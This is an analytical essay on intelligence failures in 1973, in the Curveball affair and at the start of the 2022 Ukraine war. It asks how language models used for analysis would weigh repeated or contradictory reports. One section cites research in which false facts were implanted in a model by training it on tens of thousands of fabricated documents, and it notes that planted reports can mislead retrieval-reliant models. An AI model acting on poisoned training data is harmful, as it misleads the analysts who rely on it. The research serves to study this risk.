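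At about two in the afternoon on October 6, 1973, Egyptian forces attacked across the Suez Canal and Syrian forces attacked on the Golan Heights. Israel had held the land on both fronts since defeating the two countries in the Six-Day War of 1967. The attack came on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish calendar, and Israel had started calling up its reserves only that morning. When the fighting ended 19 days later, Israel had the military advantage, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers had died.

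### The conception

After the war the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The Agranat Commission (1974) put much of the blame on what Israelis came to call "the conception." A conception, in this sense, is the ruling assumption through which an organization interprets new evidence. This one had two parts:

- Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyze the Israeli air force, above all by hitting its main airfields.
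- Syria would not launch an all-out attack unless Egypt attacked at the same time.

Israeli military intelligence assumed that Syria would not attack without Egypt, so when it judged Egypt unready, it also concluded that Syria would not attack, however many tanks Syria brought up.

For several years Egypt's leaders did believe, as the conception held, that they could not retake the Sinai Peninsula without advanced bombers or missiles from the Soviet Union. Events also seemed to confirm the conception. President Anwar Sadat called 1971 the "year of decisions" but let it end without a war, and he later made more threats without attacking.

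During 1972 Sadat adopted a different plan, which was to seize a limited area across the canal, under the protection of antiaircraft missiles, and so force a political settlement that returned the rest. He did not need the bombers for this. Zvi Zamir, who headed Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, later said he had passed on information about the new strategy. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied it. Sadat was no longer waiting for new weapons before attacking, but Zeira's analysts kept watching for them.

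### Exercises and the spring alert

In the spring of 1973 Egypt threatened war again and held a large exercise. Israel declared an alert called Blue-White, although Zeira thought an attack unlikely, and no attack came. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026), the alert cost Israel millions, embarrassed the government and made later warnings less credible. The episode also raised Zeira's standing. Shortly before the war his head of research, Arye Shalev, reminded Prime Minister Golda Meir that military intelligence had been right in May.

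The correct forecast in May that Egypt would not attack was weak support for the conception. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a collection of histories and documents, notes that negotiations had seemingly averted an Egyptian attack that month. If Sadat had been ready to fight and then decided to wait, the conception was already wrong in May, though nobody in Israel could see it.

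Egypt meanwhile accustomed the Israelis to seeing its army prepare. It repeatedly called up reservists and sent them home, and on October 1 it began another exercise, Tahrir 41, to cover the real preparations. The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on* points out that the Soviet Union had disguised its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia in the same way.

Egypt and Syria also reinforced the conception. An Israeli army investigation, reported in The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), found that both countries knew how much weight Israel gave to estimates of Arab fear. They therefore supplied large amounts of false information about how frightened they were. This was an example of Magruder's principle, because the Israelis already believed that the defeat of 1967 had deterred their neighbors.

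### The last week

Several weeks before the war, King Hussein of Jordan met Meir in secret. Early newspaper accounts said he told her plainly that Egypt and Syria were going to attack, but Brookings notes that people still dispute what he said.

The military signs were easier to read. According to The Forward, Syria had about 850 tanks near the Golan Heights by October 5, up from 250 in May, and they outnumbered Israeli tanks there eight to one. Military intelligence attributed the Syrian buildup to fear of an Israeli attack, and the Egyptian army's deployment along the canal to an exercise like those of earlier years. The Agranat Commission pointed out that no earlier deployment had been so large or so clearly directed at the front.

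On the night of October 4, Soviet aircraft began flying out the families of Soviet advisers. Zeira had no explanation for this and called it the most serious sign so far, but still did not expect an attack. At 4:45 the next afternoon, his branch received an urgent message giving the reason for the evacuation. The Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe* describes this "golden" message as a warning of the war, but the estimate remained "low probability."

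Bayes' rule can illustrate how the analysts underestimated the risk of war by explaining each sign separately. Suppose an analyst began the week with a 2 percent chance of war, or odds of 1 to 49. A deployment of the usual size might be twice as likely before a war as at other times, which would raise the chance only to 4 percent. If a deployment of unprecedented size was ten times as likely before a war, the chance would rise to 17 percent. If the evacuation was also ten times as likely, the chance would reach 67 percent. These figures are invented, and the second factor of ten is too high if the Soviets left only because they had seen the same troops. The analysts treated an unusual deployment as a usual one, so they had not raised their estimate of the chance of war before they considered the evacuation.

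On October 5, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in the research department correctly thought war certain or highly likely. The country's leaders didn't know this, because they received only the department's official estimate. General David Elazar, the chief of staff, put the regular army on high alert that day anyway (Even, 2019, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*), but he did not call up the reserves.

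A warning from Ashraf Marwan changed the official estimate overnight, after photographs and tank counts had failed to persuade officials. Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser, had been giving the Mossad inside information for years. He met Zamir in London and told him that Egypt and Syria would attack on October 6. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that an aide woke Meir with the news at 3:50 a.m., and that Marwan put the chance of an attack at 99 percent. He expected it towards evening, but it came about four hours earlier than the army had prepared for. Some writers suspect that Marwan was working for Egypt.

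### The listening devices

Besides Marwan, the leaders trusted battery-powered taps that Israel had hidden on Egyptian telephone and cable lines to warn them. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that in May the taps had helped show that the Egyptian exercise was only an exercise. Officials called them the country's insurance policy and expected at least 48 hours' notice from them.

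Zeira later told the Agranat Commission that the devices were his protection in case his analysts were wrong, because he would hear on the Egyptian lines if the conception was false. But during the week before the war he refused requests to turn them on, partly because he feared that the Egyptians would find them and partly because the conception they were meant to test had made him sure there would be no war.

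Elazar and Defense Minister Moshe Dayan believed the devices were working. On the morning of October 5, Dayan asked whether there was anything unusual on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answered, "Totally quiet."

Participants still disagree about what happened. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated the devices, says Zeira allowed only a technical check, which had ended hours before Dayan's question. Zeira said he had a document proving that the devices ran for more than nine hours and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis also thinks the devices were on, and adds that the Egyptians used paper envelopes, delivered by hand, to send the order to switch from exercise to attack. Noam Shapira, who was in charge of intercepts on the Egyptian front, doubts that the devices would have changed anything.

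Whichever of these accounts is correct, the quiet should not have reassured Dayan, because the devices were either off or unable to pick up an order delivered in an envelope. Quiet from Ultra should not have reassured the Allies in December 1944 either.

### The Agranat Commission and its critics

The Agranat Commission gave two reasons for the surprise besides the conception. Zeira had promised, without a sound basis, that he could always give the army enough warning to mobilize the reserves, and the army had built its defense plans on this promise. His department had then explained away the warnings it received. The commission also criticized leaving the national estimate to a single agency. It recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar, but cleared Dayan of direct responsibility and praised Meir for ordering full mobilization on the morning of the attack.

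Many Israelis thought this unfair to the soldiers. In a 1980 interview quoted by Al-Monitor (2013), Yitzhak Rabin said he could never have accepted conclusions that blamed the military but not the politicians. Kipnis blames Dayan and Meir more than Zeira. He thinks they assumed that Sadat would try the secret diplomacy then under way before going to war, and that they did not want a war just before an election. If so, the politicians had a ruling assumption of their own, which a better military estimate might not have changed.

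Uri Bar-Joseph argues that the leaders delayed mobilization because they were certain the listening devices would give them two days' warning. This explains why Dayan and Elazar waited even though they were uneasy about the troops opposite them, which the conception alone does not explain. Shapira's objection weakens the claim that the devices would have given warning, but not the claim that false confidence in them did harm.

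Other critics say the Israelis misjudged the Arabs themselves. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, wrote that Western officials could not imagine someone "starting an unwinnable war to restore self-respect." Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, disputes this for the American and British analysts. Declassified papers show that they understood Sadat's aims well. They repeatedly warned that he would have to fight if diplomacy failed, and saw that a limited success would be enough for him. But they underrated the Egyptian army. Rezk traces this to ideas about Arab culture and to the belief that Egypt had weakened itself by expelling its Soviet advisers in 1972.

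An American estimate of May 1973 supports Rezk. It concluded that any Egyptian attack would come despite the military consequences, not in hope of military gains. Yet by October 6 American analysts were writing that an Egyptian attack made little sense and a Syrian one would be "suicidal." Although they had understood Sadat's political reasons in the spring, they were again judging him by his military prospects. Rezk's evidence, however, concerns Washington and London. In Israel, the research department had dismissed Sadat as a weak leader, so it misjudged the man as well as his army.

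### Americans who expected war

A review by the US intelligence agencies in December 1973 called the information available before the war "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate." A CIA report of September 29 described a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions, with parts of the plan detailed down to the level of brigades. On October 4 the agencies still judged major fighting unlikely. The CIA's history gives several reasons, including a reorganization that had moved experienced Middle East analysts to other work. Analysts also assumed that Israel would know if it was in danger. Ray Cline, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, said afterwards that the Israelis had brainwashed themselves and then the Americans.

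Cline's bureau had suggested earlier in the year that an attack was likely at some point. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, went further. *NSA Was Right* (Keeley, 2023) uses the agency's declassified histories to show that by September the NSA expected an Egyptian attack in early October. Its specialists had noticed changes in how the Egyptians protected their messages, which CIA analysts took as further evidence of an exercise. The NSA was sending out about 200 reports a week on the preparations, more than most analysts could read, and finally sent a young officer to the CIA, who tried to persuade its analysts in person but failed. In London, Colonel John Davies drew the same conclusion as the NSA from intercepted signals and was equally alone.

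The NSA's account of its own success deserves some caution, since most of the original reports remain secret. But it suggests that a language model might have helped by reading all 200 reports every week and comparing the Egyptian precautions with those in past exercises. The model would still have had to decide whether the differences meant war.

### How a model could acquire the conception

Zeira had been in his post for only a year when the war began. The Agranat Commission observed that he found the conception already established in his department and adopted it. A language model new to the department could also have acquired the conception from its general training text, further training on the agency's reports, or documents retrieved from the agency's archive.

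General text from before the war would have lacked the secret reasoning about bombers and airfields, but it would have contained a great deal about Israel's victory in 1967 and the supposed unfitness of Arab armies for modern war, which the CIA lists among the accepted ideas of the time. Research cited in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) suggests that when training documents disagree, models tend to adopt the claim that appears most often or comes from sources that look trustworthy. Both tendencies would have favored the accepted ideas. A later section covers a replay of 1973 with a GPT model, as well as models trained only on old text.

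Further training on the agency's reports could have entrenched the conception more deeply in the model. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, including the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F. For each false fact, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

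The researchers then told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from common sense. They also had it look for errors in texts that repeated the falsehood, and had a second model challenge it for four turns. The first model generally held to the implanted claim, except where the claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. When the researchers merely stated a falsehood in the model's instructions, the model used the claim at first but often gave it up when challenged.

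The conception was the kind of belief that lasted in these tests. It was plausible, it contradicted no basic knowledge, and an agency would have restated it in many kinds of documents. However, real archives also contain doubts and dissents, while the artificial documents all supported one story. The experiment also did not include the difficulty that most of the reports supporting the conception were correct when they were written. A model trained on them would have learned something true about Egypt in 1971 and might have kept treating it as true after it was out of date.

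Even without such training, a model can pick up the conception from documents it retrieves from the archive each time somebody asks a question. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested how models weigh groups of retrieved documents, using 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions. When all the documents opposed a model's first answer, different documents changed the answer in 63 to 68 percent of cases, and paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70 to 77 percent. The paraphrases' advantage was modest, and when an answer did change, it took slightly more paraphrases than different documents to change it. But independent evidence was at best no more persuasive than repetition, so ten reports restating last year's estimate could have counted for as much as ten new observations.

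The order of the documents also matters. Naphade found that those placed first had more influence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same when it tested seven models on documents that disagreed with each other. A search program that listed the file by date would put the old estimates first. An officer could not rely on the model to identify which document had influenced it most. In Naphade's experiment, a Llama model did so correctly on only 26 percent of questions.

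### When a document contradicts what the model has learned

Even a model that had absorbed the conception might have dropped it after reading good evidence against it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and showed them a sentence giving a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98 percent. If a model had answered the question earlier in the conversation, the figures fell to 85 and 84 percent. For the best-known subjects they fell to 72 and 71 percent.

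The models had answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly at first, so the answers they gave up were often guesses. But in a version where the prompt reminded Claude of its earlier answer, it also gave up 93 percent of the answers it had got right.

Instructions had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, they followed the document every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the document in 6 to 12 percent of cases, and two openly available models did so in 51 and 71 percent.

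Other research finds more resistance to contrary evidence. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models did worse on tasks that required knowledge when the right response contradicted what they had learned, and relied more on their own knowledge when the document they were given was less plausible. A report of an imminent Egyptian attack would have looked implausible to a model that had learned the conception. Developers can reduce this reliance on learned knowledge. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model that learned to look things up from the beginning of its training and relies more on what it finds. Such a model would be less likely to keep an outdated belief, but it would be easier to mislead with a planted report.

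These experiments apply well to Marwan's warning, which contradicted the estimate. A model would probably have accepted it, as the Israelis did. The experiments apply less well to the evidence of the preceding week. Photographs of tanks at the canal were consistent with the claim that Egypt was holding an exercise, so a model could have accepted every photograph and kept the conception. The greater risk that week was that a model would explain the evidence innocently, as the analysts had, rather than reject it.

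*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes that a model should state its own belief and the document's claim, its confidence in each, and how much it trusts the document. In 1973 such an answer would have shown Meir that "low probability" came from an old assumption and that the week's reports pointed toward war.

### Whether wider reading would protect a model

The counterargument is that a language model is trained on a far wider range of text than any intelligence department reads. That text includes the accepted view, arguments against it, and a large literature on surprise attacks. People already knew about Barbarossa and the Ardennes by 1973. A current model has also learned about the Agranat Commission, and it could describe this case if asked how an estimate like Zeira's might fail.

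Wide reading would probably help a model list alternatives on request, but it is less certain to change the model's own estimate. Zeira's analysts had heard of Barbarossa and were still surprised. Llama had almost certainly read the correct baking temperature many times before Slocum and colleagues trained it on a false one, but that did not protect it. It resisted only falsehoods that conflicted with basic science or history, and a limited Egyptian attack was consistent with what both the conception's critics and its supporters knew of the world.

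The dissent that would have helped most was unpublished. Besides the five senior analysts, the intelligence officers of the navy and the northern command concluded from the movements they observed that Egypt or Syria was preparing for war. Their assessments did not reach the top of military intelligence. A model with access to every unit's reports could have shown these assessments to Meir, provided Zeira's branch did not control what she saw from it.

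Those officers may have judged better because secrecy rules kept them from the most sensitive sources, so they could not rely on those sources or on the theory built from them. A fresh copy of a model that had not seen the earlier estimates, as suggested for the Calais case, would be in a similar position. If its answer differed widely from that of a copy that had seen them, the earlier estimates would probably be the reason. This comparison would not work if the agency had already trained both copies on its reports.

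### The cost of overcorrection

After 1973, Israeli intelligence had strong reasons not to miss another attack. When Sadat flew to Jerusalem in 1977 to begin the talks that led to peace, military intelligence still thought the visit might be part of a deception. Amos Yadlin, a later head of military intelligence, said in 2013 that the trauma of the war had made its analysts hesitant and kept the service too focused for decades on warning of war.

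In *The Negative and the Print*, Konstantinos Nizamis, a retired Greek air force intelligence officer, argues that the lesson of 1973 also distorted Israel's view of Iran. The war led to the Begin Doctrine, under which Israel attacks hostile states before they can acquire nuclear weapons. The doctrine encouraged Israelis to treat any serious threat as existential, and Iran's missiles, nuclear program and hostile speeches fitted that pattern. Nizamis thinks Israel overlooked the possibility that Iran wanted its weapons mainly to deter an attack on its government. He says the predictions behind the February 2026 strikes, including a quick collapse of the regime and Iranian restraint in the Strait of Hormuz, all proved wrong.

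The link to 1973 is hard to establish. Israel had a much more recent shock in the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and Nizamis quotes an analysis that ties current policy to that attack. Planners who expected the regime to fall quickly and retaliate weakly also underestimated Iran's strength, even if they exaggerated its intention to destroy Israel, so their failed predictions do not show simple overestimation. Nizamis calls his findings about 2026 provisional. The 1977 visit is better evidence that a service can overlearn a lesson, because analysts then doubted a real offer of peace.

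Part of the problem is that people confuse how likely war is with whether to prepare for it. Suppose the added harm of being attacked without mobilizing is 20 times the harm of mobilizing. The government should then mobilize whenever the chance of war exceeds 5 percent, although 19 out of 20 alerts at that level would be false. The Agranat Commission reasoned similarly when it concluded that Elazar should have sought a partial mobilization early in the week, given the forces facing Israel. Israel could have called up some of its reserves even if Zeira had kept his low estimate.

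An agency that trained a model mainly on missed attacks, or punished it only for misses, might end up with one that treated every exercise as cover for an attack. Its warnings would then lose their value, as Blue-White's had. The agency would do better to reward the model for accurate probabilities in quiet weeks as well as on the eve of wars, and let ministers decide how small a risk justifies an alert.

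## Curveball, 2000 to 2004: one informant counted as many

After the Gulf War of 1991, American intelligence agencies learned that they had badly underestimated Iraq's biological weapons, and like the Israelis after 1973, they were afraid of repeating their mistake. Iraq denied having had an offensive program until 1995, when UN inspectors showed that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. A few years later, an Iraqi refugee in Germany described germ-weapon laboratories mounted on trailers to evade the inspectors, and American analysts found the story easy to believe.

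In October 2002 the agencies issued a national estimate expressing "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, as part of the case for war. The United States and its allies invaded the next month and found no such laboratories, because the refugee, whom the Americans called Curveball, had made them up.

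### A hundred reports from one man

Germany's intelligence service interviewed Curveball, a chemical engineer, and shared the results with the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The DIA sent other American agencies almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the total as 112 in one passage and 95 in another. Curveball said that Iraq had built seven mobile production units, one of which had begun work as early as 1997, and that an accident in 1998 had killed 12 technicians.

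Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, interpreters translated his words into German, and DIA officers translated the German reports into English. The DIA did not try to check whether he was truthful. Its officers saw their role as passing on the reports and thought the analysts should judge the source.

The analysts grew more certain, although they still depended on Curveball. In December 2000 an assessment attributed the claim to "credible reporting from a single source" and added that the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. A year later the national estimate stated that Iraq had transportable production facilities, and attributed this to multiple sources. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that without Curveball, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile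 program and was trying to buy components for one.

### The supporting sources

Powell's speech cited four people, with Curveball first. The second was a civil engineer, also an asylum seeker, who supplied a single report on mobile facilities in June 2001 and contradicted it in October 2003. The third described units on trailers and railway cars, and investigators later credited him with either one report or eight.

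The fourth was an Iraqi major introduced to the DIA by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein. His one report concerned research laboratories rather than production. The DIA officer who questioned him thought somebody had coached him, and in May 2002 the agency issued a notice calling some of his information "pure fabrication." But it did not withdraw the report or attach the notice to it. By July analysts were using the report again, and it went into the October estimate and Powell's speech.

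Powell's four sources were different people, but the other three added much less than their number suggested. Some of their credibility came from Curveball. A Defense Department specialist working at the CIA recalled that nobody had given the civil engineer's report much credence when it arrived, and asked, "Why now?" Analysts cited such reports as confirmation of Curveball, so the argument was partly circular.

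The analysts also treated satellite photographs as corroboration because they could find the sites he had named, but the photographs showed no mobile plants. A real building where he said there was one suggested that he had been there or read about it, which was about as likely whether he was lying or telling the truth about its purpose. At one site, a wall stood across the route that the trailers supposedly took. Two foreign services pointed this out in 2001, and the analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.

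### Doubts that did not reach readers

The specialist at the CIA was the only American official to meet Curveball before the war. At their meeting in May 2000, Curveball had a severe hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the Germans were calling him "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said, but that some of his behavior was typical of a fabricator.

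The CIA's weapons analysts knew about these concerns and still believed him, while many analysts at other agencies were unaware of them. The Senate committee concluded that the CIA had withheld important information about his reliability from people who needed it, and that the estimate did not convey the uncertainties about its sources.

In the autumn of 2002 a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be inventing his story. The division chief passed this on but did not think it very important, because he assumed the agency had other sources for the claim. In December one of the division chief's managers argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. The CIA's leading analyst on the subject replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated, and her view prevailed. The National Security Archive, a research group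 that publishes declassified documents, says the Germans refused to certify Curveball's information or hand over the original interview transcripts.

The specialist e-mailed his objections the day before Powell's speech. His superior replied that the war was going to happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say." The superior later told the Senate committee that he was trying to calm a friend down and that the objections were not new. Senior CIA officials disagree about who told whom what that winter, but there is no evidence that anyone told Powell about the objections.

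It remains unclear how much Curveball claimed. Powell called him an eyewitness to the production of germ weapons. But in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, five senior German intelligence officials say he never claimed to have produced such weapons or to have seen anyone else do so, and that they warned the Americans of this. The officials had good reason to distance themselves from him after the war, and their service had agreed in December 2002 to let the Americans use his information in public.

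Investigators discredited his story once they could work in Iraq. His former supervisors said his office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed it had started the program. Travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The Germans finally let the CIA question him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. In May the agency formally declared his reports fabricated and recalled them.

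### A private lie

The CIA suspected that Curveball had lied to obtain permanent asylum. Its investigators found no sign that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else was directing him, although the major may have had coaching. Iraq's government had nothing to do with the story and was denying that it had such weapons. The case was therefore a private lie that misled a government rather than a strategic deception.

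This should have made the lie easier to detect. Unlike Garbo, whose handlers coordinated several channels, Curveball had nobody to keep his story consistent, so its contradictions remained. A competent intelligence service would not have invented a route that passed through a wall, or an accident witnessed by a man who was out of the country at the time.

Yet the analysts' fear of state deception made Curveball's claims harder to discredit. They knew Iraq had hidden weapons before, so they attributed missing evidence to concealment. One CIA memorandum mentioned years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors and concluded that the laboratories were "well hidden." On that reasoning, failing to find the laboratories could not count against Curveball.

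### The arithmetic of double counting

Suppose an analyst gives even odds that the laboratories exist, then receives four reports, each three times as likely if the laboratories exist as if they do not. If the reports are independent, the analyst should multiply the odds by three for each report, which raises them to 81 to 1, or about 99 percent. If all four come from one informant and the later reports only repeat the first, the analyst should multiply only once, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Treating the repeated reports as independent would therefore make the chance of error seem to be about 1 percent when it is 25 percent.

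The effect is larger with a hundred reports. Even if the laboratories' existence made each report only 1.1 times as likely, treating the reports as independent would multiply the odds that the laboratories existed by nearly 14,000.

Most real reports fall between copies and independent evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for measurements with normally distributed errors. If the errors have correlation ρ, *k* measurements are worth *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. As a rough guide, four reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent reports, which would raise the analyst's probability from 50 to about 85 percent. A hundred reports with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1.

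The main risk with Curveball was that his whole story was false. Suppose there was an even chance that he made it up. A fabricator would tell the story whether or not the laboratories existed, but an honest engineer would tell it only if they did. The story is then twice as likely if the laboratories existed, so an analyst who had put their existence at 50 percent should raise that to 67 percent. More reports from him would not change this figure if a fabricator could supply details as readily as an honest man. Only evidence about Curveball himself, or evidence from another source, could raise the figure further.

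### What an automated system could have flagged

The most useful warning would have been that nearly all the detail came from one man, and the agencies had the data to give it. A system would have needed an identifier for the source of each report, because the text did not always make the source obvious. With those identifiers, a simple count would have been enough, without any AI. The CIA's weapons analysts already knew what the count would show, but it would have helped readers of the estimate and the division chief who assumed there were other sources.

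A system could also have linked the major's report to the notice that he was a fabricator, since the DIA had issued both. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on Powell's speech but did not realize that the speech used the major's information.

The CIA had both Curveball's description of the site and photographs of a wall that contradicted it, so a machine could have compared them. But the analysts had already seen the contradiction and explained it away, so an automated flag would have helped only if someone else had also received it.

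An AI system would not have had access to other warnings. Without the German transcripts, no system in Washington could have checked whether the DIA's reports exaggerated what Curveball said. The CIA kept some of its messages about his behavior from other agencies, so a model working for the State Department would not have seen them. A system would have had the German representative's remark at lunch only if someone had written it down and shared it. Curveball's travel records and former supervisors were in Iraq. A system could still have reported that no American agency had verified his identity or read the original interviews, because people in the government knew this.

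### Whether language models count copies as confirmation

The retrieval experiments in the section on 1973 found that several paraphrases of one document can influence a model's answer as much as several different documents. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested repetition more directly, using news reports about invented people so that the models could not rely on their training data. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

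| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

All four models are now old. The two small ones, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Flash accepted almost any claim after reading it once. Pro's rise from 64 to 76 percent could be chance, and it followed the note completely. But when the three reports had different wording, Pro accepted every false claim, and it still accepted 36 percent when a note explained that the reports were rewrites of one story.

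Software that searches for matching text would not have solved the Curveball problem. Metales and colleagues found that such a program linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of the versions an AI had reworded. They also tried counting the new names in a later report. This separated reworded copies from independent reports very well, but caught only 17 percent of real news articles that drew on the same source in other ways. Curveball's later reports contained new places and details, so such a test would probably have classed many of them as independent.

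Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that if the same words could have come from one source or from several, a program cannot tell which from the text alone. They also show that the number of records matters even when the words stay the same. Splitting one source's 160 words into four records increased their influence on four small models by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging the words of four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. The DIA decided how many reports to make from Curveball's interviews, so its filing practice alone could have changed a model's answer.

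### Knowing that two reports share an origin

A model may recognize that sources share an origin and still count them as independent. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical papers, since one clinical trial often produces several. In one case, GPT-5.5 read the main report of a migraine drug trial and correctly identified which of two further papers came from a different trial in all ten attempts. When it had to weigh the evidence instead, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent support in all five attempts. The same happened in two other cases.

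This is closer to Curveball's reports than copied news is, because each paper contained something new. In each of two later cases, GPT-5.5 made the error in four of five attempts without an instruction to group the papers by trial, and in none with it. It still gave credit to the trial that was independent. But these are only five medical cases, and the instruction worked less consistently for other models. The grouped version also gave the model the trial identifiers, and many readers in 2002 lacked the equivalent source identifiers.

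Counting each source only once can discard real evidence. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, two sources each supplied three reports, and every report had a 65 percent chance of being right. The prompt stated how closely a source's reports depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer exactly. When a source's three reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without special instructions. Told to count each source once, they did so in all 744 cases, and the lost evidence made them less accurate. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, less accurate in those cases, but more accurate when a source's reports were pure copies.

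The best recent models can therefore do the arithmetic if someone tells them how dependent the reports are, but nobody could have given them that number for Curveball. A better approach would be to group all his reports under one name and keep their details, which were useless for multiplying the odds but included the route through the wall.

### How models weigh the quality of a source

Repetition can also overcome a model's preference for a better source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models normally favored a government source's figure over a conflicting one from a social media account, but this could reverse when the same account gave its figure twice. Asking the models to consider credibility and repetition reduced the effect but did not remove it.

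Models differ greatly in which qualities of a source affect their choices. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed, then swapped the sources' accuracy records. GPT-6 Sol always identified the source with the better record and always switched its choice to that source. GPT-5.4 also always identified that source, but the swap shifted its choices by only 6 percentage points.

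Their positions reversed when the researchers varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. This moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55 and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. The scenarios had no correct answer, and GPT-6 Sol may have given priority to track records when it had them. But an agency that replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-6 Sol could have acquired a system that gave more weight to the warning about the major and less to how much depended on Curveball, so it would need to test for both.

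The label on a source can matter as much as its record. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even if nothing confirms that the message came from that source. The October estimate called Curveball a defector the agencies deemed "credible." The analysts apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but most readers would have taken the word as a judgment of the man. The DIA likewise called the major reliable in its original report, despite its own officer's doubts. A model reading these documents would have had the same misleading labels as everyone else.

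### American standards for tracing claims

US intelligence analysts now work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose standards include objectivity, independence from politics and the ability to trace a judgment to its sources. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from a US Air Force unit, asks how to verify that AI summaries meet these standards. It warns that a language model may invent a source or give different answers to the same input, but it reports no test results.

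Checking that every citation is real and supports its sentence would catch invented sources but would not have caught the main error of 2002. A summary could cite a hundred genuine reports from one informant, quote each one correctly and still leave the reader believing that a hundred people had described mobile laboratories. The estimate's reference to multiple sources was also literally true.

To test for this error, an examiner would give a model a file in which one informant is the source of most of the reports and a separate notice discredits another informant. The examiner would then check whether the model's summary shows how many people made the claim, which of them the agency has questioned directly, and how much the conclusion depends on each. The results from Krishna and colleagues suggest also checking the model's final probability, because a model can describe its sources correctly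 and still count one of them twice.

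## Ukraine, 2022: allies who read similar evidence differently

The false reports about Iraq made other governments slower to believe American intelligence. In the autumn of 2021 Washington and London began warning their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, but officials in Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted it. Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, and tried to seize Kyiv. The Americans and British had been right about the attack, but American intelligence, like most outside experts, had expected Ukraine to lose quickly. Within six weeks the Russians had retreated from the capital.

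### What Washington and London said

By October 2021 White House officials thought they were facing the start of an enormous crisis, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). Troop movements and other intelligence suggested that President Vladimir Putin meant to attack. President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to show Putin how much Washington knew. American officials also began sharing details with European governments and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky.

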